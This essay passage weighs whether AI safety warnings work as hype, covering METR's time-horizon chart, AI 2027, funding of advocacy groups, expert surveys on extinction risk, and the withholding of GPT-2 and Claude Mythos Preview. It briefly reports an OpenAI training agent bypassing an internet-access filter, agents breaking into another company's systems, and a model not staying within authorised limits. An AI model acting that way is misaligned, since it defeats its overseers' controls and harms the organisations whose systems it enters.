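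Some defenders of the AI safety movement argue that less careful companies would have led the field if the movement had stayed out. This may be right, but nobody can check it, because the movement did not stay out. The same argument also became the standard reason for starting another company. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's direction, and each new competitor gave the others more reason to hurry.

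The strongest case that safety advocates produced hype, rather than just helping to found a company, concerns the years around 2010. The belief that a small start-up could build AGI then went well beyond the evidence, and Yudkowsky's circle helped to make it respectable among a few rich investors. By 2023, investors had working products to judge and much less need of his opinion.

### How safety research becomes publicity

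*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes an overlapping community of effective altruists, people concerned with the distant future and researchers on human extinction. Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions. They then take jobs in companies, universities and government, where they continue to spread its ideas.

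This helps to explain how a forecast can gain authority as people repeat it. A forecaster might post an estimate on a forum, a researcher might cite it in a paper, and a former member of the same forum might repeat it in a briefing for a minister. The minister would then have heard one opinion from what look like three sources. But such ties are common in other fields too, and climate scientists and heart surgeons also share training, favourite journals and friends in government. Ahmed and colleagues show that the community is close-knit, which is a reason to check whether its estimates are independent, but they don't measure how much the community has changed the public's expectations.

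### METR's chart

METR is a non-profit in California that tests whether AI models could become dangerous. In March 2025 its researchers published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, with a chart that has since become one of the most widely shared images in AI. They collected 170 tasks, most of them in software, which ranged from choices that take a person a few seconds to projects that take about 30 hours. Skilled people did the tasks against the clock, or the researchers estimated the time, and AI models attempted the same tasks. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results, which has this form:

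P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

A model's chance of completing a task falls as the task gets longer, measured by how long it takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The researchers plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. In November 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent. These two figures give a slope, b, of about 0.58, so the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. On a task twice as long as the 50 per cent horizon, the model still has an estimated 40 per cent chance of success. The statistical uncertainty was also large, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for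 the 50 per cent horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

METR's researchers say that a five-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, and doesn't mean that a model can work alone for five hours or do any five-hour job. The tasks are tidier than most office work because a computer usually has to be able to score the result. The people who did them often lacked a regular employee's background knowledge, so they probably took longer.

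When other people use the chart, they leave out most of these limits. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia, an investor in OpenAI, published an essay, *2026: This is AGI*. It cites METR's trend and extends it to 2037, when AI agents would reliably do work that takes a human expert a century. A century of full-time work is about 200,000 hours, more than 6,000 times as long as METR's longest tasks in 2025. OpenAI used the measure more soberly in the technical document for GPT-5, which reported METR's estimate of about two and a quarter hours.

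METR also extrapolated in the summary of its 2025 paper, which says that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that now take people a month, "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks". METR states that condition clearly and spends part of the paper testing it on messier tasks. Sequoia's extrapolation to century-long tasks is much closer to what Nordmann complained about.

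METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it publishes its methods and error bars. The chart isn't hype by the definition used here, but it has become excellent publicity, partly because investors trust a safety group's measurement more than a company's. The group could avoid this only by measuring progress in secret, which would leave governments to rely on the companies' own figures.

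### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story with forecasts attached. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and within months its systems become far more capable than people. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the race with China continues and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, although a very small group holds most of the power.

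AI 2027 spread through a website with moving charts, a long podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel and a New York Times article by Kevin Roose. In May 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. AI 2027 was meant to make readers fear a race, but Vance was still worried about losing one after he read it.

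The title *AI 2027* also sounded more exact than the forecasts behind it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year for the decisive advances. Their estimates were spread roughly from 2026 to the 2040s, and Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when they published. A title that gave this range would have attracted fewer readers.

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. It concerned the model behind the forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. In one version, METR's horizon doubles, and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for all later growth is:

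5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whether AI models today can do only one-second tasks or five-hour ones. titotal argued that the team had built its conclusion into the forecast this way and had little evidence for the shape of the curve. Another objection was that a graph the team had shared to illustrate the forecast did not come from its model.

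Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. The team defended the accelerating curve by arguing that longer tasks eventually stop demanding new skills. A person who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year project, so at some point an AI's horizon might grow very quickly. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last. Events can test the scenario's dates, but the model already had this weakness when it was published. Its charts implied more precision than the evidence could support, which is hype by the definition used here, even though the authors published their assumptions and dreaded the outcome they described.

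### Who pays for the warnings

Techdirt calls the work of some campaigners "panic as a business", because they earn their living from fear of AI. Anyone paid to study a danger, such as people who monitor volcanoes, has a similar financial interest, but the amount of money involved is still relevant.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on AI. According to Politico, it set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in Congress, government departments and think tanks.

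Techdirt reports that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and that his foundation supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million budget for 2021. Also in 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made the institute far richer than most campaign groups by giving it digital coins that Politico valued at about $665 million.

Wilcox writes that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which offers news organisations grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows at outlets including the Guardian and Fast Company. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Tarbell says its donors have no control over what its journalists write. Even so, readers of an article about Anthropic should be told if one of the company's investors helped pay for it.

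Wilcox also reports that DEY, a public relations firm that has worked with people associated with MIRI, was seeking interviews for Jacob Coxon the day after he resigned. That makes the publicity look organised, but it is weak evidence about the resignation itself, since someone who thinks his former employer might kill everyone has good reason to want interviews.

The AI industry has far more money than safety advocates. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments equal to Georgetown's five-year grant every 35 minutes, on average. Most of that spending went to buildings and chips, so advertising is a fairer comparison. OpenAI's one-minute commercial during the 2025 Super Bowl reportedly cost about $14 million, more than four times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows. Industry donors have also put over $100 million into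 a political fund that opposes strict AI laws.

These figures don't support the idea that charitable money is the main reason people expect so much from AI. It is more likely to influence specialised policy debates, where fewer people take part. A small grant can have a large effect there if it pays for the only person in a senator's office who understands AI.

### The advocates' replies

Safety advocates answer that a warning has to describe the thing it warns about. An engineer who thinks a dam could burst has to say how much water is behind it, even if the figure impresses people who invest in hydroelectric power. This is a good defence of talking about powerful AI at all, but it doesn't excuse giving a date without evidence or leaving out the chance that nothing will happen.

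Safety advocates also point out that many of them oppose the AI companies. Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should stop the training of powerful AI and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, a proposal unlikely to attract investors. His opposition is good evidence that he doesn't intend to promote the companies. But people who say that advocates feed hype by accident can accept this and still argue that he has helped the companies, because Altman credits him with helping to found two of those he wants to shut down.

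Another reply is that critics often use the label "criti-hype" instead of making an argument. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how people who worry about catastrophe object when critics dismiss their concerns as criti-hype, alarmism or religion without explaining why the danger is unreal. The paper also finds that both sides tend to think technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously, and that they support many of the same rules. It traces much of the dispute to different estimates of how likely people are to build AI that nobody can control. Someone who thinks this almost impossible will see any serious discussion of it as exaggerating what AI can do, while someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent will think that most companies' advertising leaves out the most important fact about the product.

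Finally, advocates say that if they stopped talking, companies would keep promoting AI and the public would hear the promises without the warnings. MIRI went partly silent in 2018, when it announced that it would keep most new research private by default because it worried that its work might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Over the next four years, OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and expectations rose with little contribution from MIRI. In early 2024, MIRI announced that persuading the public and governments would become its main priority.

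## The view that the warnings are sincere and the hype charge fails

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, rejects the accusation that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products look powerful, to distract the public from present harms, or to win rules that shut out smaller competitors. He calls all of these stories "clearly false".

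His reasons are that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". The second reason has the best evidence, and the first goes further than the evidence supports.

### Are independent experts as worried?

Alexander relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the project removed those it had invited by mistake.

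One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording has hardly changed since the previous round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each researcher saw one of three randomly chosen versions. One was general, one specified that people had been unable to control advanced AI, and one set a time limit of 100 years.

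Of the 1,489 researchers who answered, 51 per cent put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. The average answer was 18.2 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. But Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers put it at 1 per cent or less. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

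People often wrongly shorten the result to "half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone". The 10 per cent also covers a future in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control of their affairs.

Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, so worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. Grace responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents were offered payment, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else that year.

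That makes it unlikely that committed safety advocates produced the result. But it also means that many of the experts had barely considered the question before answering it, which is a reason to doubt their expertise on it. The response rate in 2023 was 15 per cent, so the check may be less reassuring for that round.

The possible size of the bias is easy to work out. In a discussion of the 2023 round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. The same assumption applied to the 2024 figures gives:

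51 ÷ (51 + 3 × 49) = 0.26, or 26 per cent

So even with a strong bias, about a quarter of the researchers invited would put the probability at 10 per cent or more. The title of Scientific American's article on the 2023 round, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, goes too far if it means that the worry would disappear in a better sample.

The numbers are still rough guesses. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Changing the question moved the researchers' answers by 56 years, so their estimates of extinction risk can't be very precise either.

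Most of them also worry more about other risks than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, while 46 per cent saw the same in a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer.

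Alexander can't show that outsiders are "just as" worried as company staff without a comparable survey of company staff, which this one is not. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably includes too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Staff who speak out tend to give frightening figures. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was for extinction alone and within ten years, which is much more alarming than a median of 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment at any time.

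Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's Czech summary, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about one half and Neel Nanda puts it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that people with something to say were the most likely to agree, so the series can't show what the typical employee thinks.

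Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the dangers of AI, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. The advertising theory predicts the reverse, since LeCun is the one with a company to promote, but three people are too few to show much. Alexander calls Hinton unaffiliated, but Hinton worked at Google until he began his public warnings.

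Other independent experts reject the warnings. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that the predictions are too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI that tried to make a deadly virus would probably fail.

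Experts are divided, but the worry is common among people who have no AI company to promote. This means companies can't have invented it as a sales pitch, though they may have amplified it.

### What the founders said before they had anything to sell

On 27 October 2013 Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Yudkowsky and others to discuss MIRI's strategy for dealing with the danger of superintelligent AI. MIRI later published a 62-page edited transcript. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Amodei would not start Anthropic for another seven years, so he was not promoting a product. His attendance doesn't establish how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

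By July 2017 Amodei was working at OpenAI. He said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety, and that he hoped the organisations developing AI could be made to cooperate instead of racing each other. According to a New Yorker account cited by Alexander, Amodei took this idea to his colleagues and hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

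In September 2026 Amodei published an essay that again called on AI companies to coordinate, this time to slow down. He started talking about the danger in 2013, which he would not have done if he were inventing it for a share sale in 2026. His record is strong evidence that he believes the danger is real, though he may have several reasons for choosing when to publicise it.

Altman's sincerity is harder to judge from his record. His blog post on the threat from superhuman AI came out in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. His email to Musk that May was private, but it could also have been a sales pitch, because Altman wanted Musk's support and Musk, a potential donor, was already known for his fear of AI. When Musk sued, he accused Altman of exploiting that fear to get his help.

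Other messages released through the lawsuit are more useful, because the founders were arguing with each other. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", since it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk during negotiations over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. They said OpenAI's purpose was to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled AGI, and objected that Musk's terms could let him become a dictator.

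These messages suggest that the founders took AGI seriously even when they had no audience to impress. But both complaints also served a practical purpose. Musk was urging Brockman to pay whatever it took to recruit the best people, and Brockman and Sutskever were trying to limit Musk's control. They also mainly feared that the wrong person would control AGI, not that nobody would. In private notes from 2017, which came out in the same case, Brockman asked what would take him personally to $1 billion. He could have cared about both his fortune and the future of humanity.

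### Would it be a foolish plot?

Alexander's third argument is that no sensible company would sell its product by warning that it may kill everyone. A government that believed the warning might shut the company down.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who is writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, had made a similar case in December 2024. He noted that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology companies, so if fear of extinction served the industry, their leaders should have been spreading it. Musk was the only one of those leaders who said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which has gained as much from the boom as anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely also retells a story from Metz's *Genius Makers* in which Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook met Musk in 2014 and wanted him to tone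 down his warnings. Zuckerberg evidently saw the warnings as a risk rather than free advertising, since he worried that lawmakers would think companies like his were going to harm the world.

Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei had become more cheerful as their companies grew. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but that November he said he didn't think everyone was going to die. In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay about how good the future could be with AI. Lovely suggested that investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation had given both men reasons to sound less alarming.

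His comparison is good evidence against an industry-wide plan, but it doesn't rule out advertising by a few companies. Microsoft sells office software to cautious customers and has little use for a reputation for danger, but a start-up asking investors for billions before it has much revenue might want one.

The pattern has since changed as well. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were far richer than in 2024, yet Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for slower development, as Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports. Zuckerberg and Huang still opposed a broad slowdown. If growing companies have reasons to play down danger, something must have outweighed those reasons for Amodei, Altman and Musk. The attack on Hugging Face that July is a plausible explanation, and the prospect of share sales is a more cynical one.

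A warning could also be less foolish than Alexander thinks, because it costs a company little if nobody acts on it. Suppose that a warning makes investors value a company 5 per cent more highly, but adds a probability p that the government will close it and leave the shares worthless. The company breaks even when:

1.05 × (1 − p) = 1, so p = 0.048

A self-interested executive would gain from the warning if it raised the risk of a shutdown by less than about 5 percentage points. The danger of new laws was not negligible. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already backing legislation to pause AI development, cited Jacob Coxon's resignation when he invited senators to a briefing on the dangers. But President Trump dismissed the warnings, so an executive could reasonably have expected to avoid a shutdown.

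The argument makes a plot less likely, but companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and this one is foolish only if enough people believe the warning. The argument is therefore weaker than the evidence about what founders said in 2013 and 2015.

### What individuals gave up

Sacrificing something for a belief is better evidence of sincerity than just stating the belief. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the sacrifice, which varies a great deal among the best-known cases.

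Hinton probably lost little when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason. He also said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his remarks affected Google. Alexander recounts that Hinton has since put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Leaving gave him freedom and a larger audience, but it would be odd for a man at the end of a celebrated career to spend his retirement warning, without believing it, that his life's work might kill everyone.

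Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company expected him to promise not to criticise it, and he refused, although this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public, so he kept his shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. His choice is hard to explain as advertising for OpenAI.

Coxon's case lies between these two. He was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months or so at Anthropic. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile conservative report, cites his statement to Axios that he left before his Anthropic shares had vested. Leaving meant giving up the chance to earn those shares just as Anthropic was preparing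 to go public, so he had a financial reason to stay, contrary to RedState's inference that he had no financial stake in the company. Alexander thinks he probably lost millions, but no published figure confirms this.

Coxon also still owns shares in OpenAI, so he stands to gain if his warnings of extinction raise the value of AI companies, and to lose if they bring regulation that lowers profits. The shares give him a possible motive, but resigning would have been an inefficient way to pursue it, since he could have kept his job and posted optimistic messages instead.

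His account of the companies is more informative than his finances. In the posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he writes that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. An advertiser would exaggerate in public. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Hubinger backed him while still employed at Anthropic and, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, admitted that the company had no plan yet. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, also warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would soon lose control of AI for good.

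In television interviews summarised by Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026), Coxon stressed that today's models pose no significant risk of extinction and said the worst they could do was hack something. He was extrapolating a year or more ahead, to models that could improve themselves. That makes his warning a poor advertisement for the models Anthropic was selling at the time, though investors pay for future models too.

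In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Some of them spread his statements. Supporters of rapid AI development took this as proof of a plan to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. People who believe in a danger also help each other publicise it, so the coordination fits either explanation. Giving up a well-paid job is easier to explain if he was sincere.

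### What the companies gave up

OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer and autumn of 2026. It announced on 18 August that, for two weeks, it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In late September, an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

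These decisions slowed OpenAI relative to its competitors, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger existed only in its publicity. They are much weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction. A carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. OpenAI had a similar reason to act once its agents had broken into another company's systems, because few businesses would want to buy an agent that ignores the limits they set.

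Anthropic moved in the other direction earlier in the year by dropping a commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The commitment appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it expects to need as its models become more capable. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

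Critics can reasonably ask why a company would keep building a product it thinks might kill everyone just because someone else is building one. The usual answer is that a less careful company would take its place if it stopped. Coxon resigned, but he believes Amodei is completely sincere and blames competition. He told NBC that a company will cut corners if doing the work safely takes ten years and competition allows only two.

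According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is a problem of coordination and could simply stop on their own. He may be right, but he and Amodei disagree about what a company should do if its leaders are frightened. A sincere leader who thinks stopping alone is useless would have removed the commitment, and so would a greedy one who wants the revenue, so the removal doesn't show which motive was behind it. It does make Anthropic's next promise less credible, because the company has shown that it will rewrite a commitment that might become expensive.

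### What sincerity leaves open

The evidence seriously weakens the theory that executives invented a danger to advertise AI. Many people with nothing to sell share the fear, and Amodei had been discussing it for years before he had a company. The theory could still be true of individual statements. Altman in particular has changed his tone so often that his early blog post doesn't show that everything he has said since is sincere.

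Alexander's case is about motives, so it answers people who allege a plot, but not Serazio. It barely weakens the functional version of the hype charge, in which warnings help to sell AI whatever the speaker intends. Kokotajlo could be completely sincere in sacrificing $2 million, and investors could still read *AI 2027* and decide to buy shares in AI companies.

Alexander's evidence about the founders helps his opponents in one respect. If Amodei and Altman believed before they had companies that AI would become powerful enough to threaten humanity, they also believed it would become powerful enough to be worth a fortune. This gave them reason both to warn the public and to start a company, and they could present their belief to investors in good faith.

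Fear may also help AI companies hire. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne says that AI companies find doomsday arguments tempting because such arguments attract certain kinds of recruits. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, but he offers no figures. Someone who thinks AI could end the world has a strong reason to work where the most capable models are built, and may accept a job there that they would otherwise refuse.

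Once people work at an AI company, belief and self-interest can reinforce each other. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. That belief is an honourable reason to stay, and it also lets him keep his job. Jeffrey Ladish concluded instead that AI needs real government oversight, and left Anthropic. As people like Ladish leave and people like Nanda stay, companies end up with employees who are afraid of AI but think they should help to build it, even if no manager planned this. Mary Phuong, who also works at Google DeepMind, told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

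A later column in Zeteo makes the same complaint more harshly. It argues that people outside the companies can't tell whether the staff are building an extinction machine or inflating a bubble before share sales, and suggests they may be doing both. It holds Hubinger's sincerity against him, because he believes AI may kill everyone and still develops it.

An executive who sincerely fears extinction still decides whether to publish a warning before or after a funding round. Conversations from 2013 aren't evidence of how anyone made such choices in 2026, and the messages disclosed in Musk's lawsuit are mostly about who would own and control OpenAI.

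## Do warnings of danger raise money and sales?

If warnings of danger sell AI, then investors pay more for a company, or customers buy more from it, than they would have without the warnings. Nobody can observe the same company both with and without its warnings, so a funding round that follows a frightening speech proves little by itself.

### Gains and costs

A warning can persuade investors that a company's models are powerful and will earn more. It can also lead them to expect new laws, lawsuits and nervous customers. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion, and a warning makes them think its models are worth another $80 billion. Suppose also that the company would lose $400 billion if the government delayed its next model by a year. The table compares a government that mostly ignores the warning with one that takes it seriously. All the figures are invented.

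| Effect on the company's value ($ billion) | Government ignores it | Government takes it seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Greater belief in the models | +80 | +80 |
| Higher chance of a year's delay (5 or 15 percentage points) | −20 | −60 |
| Lawsuits and insurance | −10 | −25 |
| Customers who stay away | −15 | −30 |
| Total | +35 | −35 |

The warning impresses investors equally in both cases, but it adds $35 billion in the first and subtracts $35 billion in the second. The argument that warnings make AI look powerful accounts only for the first case.

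President Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. But Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos returned in a limited form after the company added safeguards. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) concluded that investors may value AI companies less if the government can delay their best products.

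Extinction itself should have surprisingly little effect on a share price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, on his site thezvi, jokes that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. Suppose that a share has a 60 per cent chance of being worth $80 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth $200, and that in the remaining 10 per cent of cases everyone dies. The buyer's other investments would be worthless in those cases too, so he can leave them out of the comparison:

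(0.6 × $80 + 0.3 × $200) ÷ 0.9 = $120

If the chance of extinction doubles and the other two outcomes keep the same proportions, the answer is still $120. A warning about hacking or lawsuits is different, because the shareholder would be alive to lose money. This supports the advertising theory as it applies to investors, since the most extreme warning may cost a company least. Someone who expected to die soon would have less reason to save, but that would lower the price of every investment, not just shares in AI companies.

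### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It published samples of the model's writing, including a fluent news story about unicorns in the Andes, but released only a version about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and said other researchers would be able to reproduce the work.

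Critics replied within days. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked for Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its results harder to reproduce. In a response titled "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues", Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University treated GPT-2 as ordinary progress in a busy field. Part of their complaint was really about the newspapers, some of which left out OpenAI's doubts and reported that the AI was too dangerous to release.

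OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had published a model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to build. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its research partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the half-sized version that was already public scored 6.72. Holding back the last version for three more months can't have prevented much harm, although OpenAI didn't know that in February.

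The episode made OpenAI famous, but OpenAI had no commercial product until June 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3. Any financial benefit in 2019 must therefore have come from investors. The obvious candidate is Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model.

Microsoft's internal emails suggest that it invested in OpenAI out of fear of a competitor. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become very worried about how many years Microsoft was behind Google in training large models. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to do the deal with OpenAI. Scott's email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Parts of it are blacked out, so GPT-2's dangers may have come up, but the published parts are about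 what Google could do and Microsoft couldn't.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic already had a large business when it announced on 7 April 2026 that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay five times the price of its best public model. So Anthropic was introducing Mythos to some of the richest customers in the world while refusing to sell it to most people. OpenAI had made no such offer when it withheld GPT-2.

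Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing" on a podcast later that month. He compared Anthropic to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. The comparison improves on the usual advertising theory because it explains why a customer would pay. A bank buys Mythos to find the holes in its own software before a thief with a similar model does. The complaint is odd coming from Altman, who signed the extinction statement in 2023 while running a company that sold AI.

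OpenAI was restricting its own models at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported on 28 April that OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. Within days Altman announced that a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go first to people defending critical systems. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI's model had similar abilities and the company had similar worries about who might use it, though one could also read the restrictions as imitation of a successful sales technique.

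The best outside evidence on whether Anthropic exaggerated comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking exercises. AISI also had Mythos attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three out of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. But the simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

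The security company AISLE was more sceptical. Its researchers gave the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised to small, cheap models that anyone can download. All eight models they tried detected one of Anthropic's main examples, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself, a conclusion that suits its business because it sells such a system.

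AISLE gave the small models an easier task than the one Mythos had performed. It had already picked out the relevant code, whereas Mythos had to search entire programs and then write working attacks. The experiment showed that recognising some of these flaws doesn't take an exceptional model, so Anthropic's examples were less impressive than they looked, but it didn't show that the small models could have found the flaws unaided. Given this limitation and AISI's results, the warning about Mythos is reasonably well supported, and it was not hype by the definition used here.

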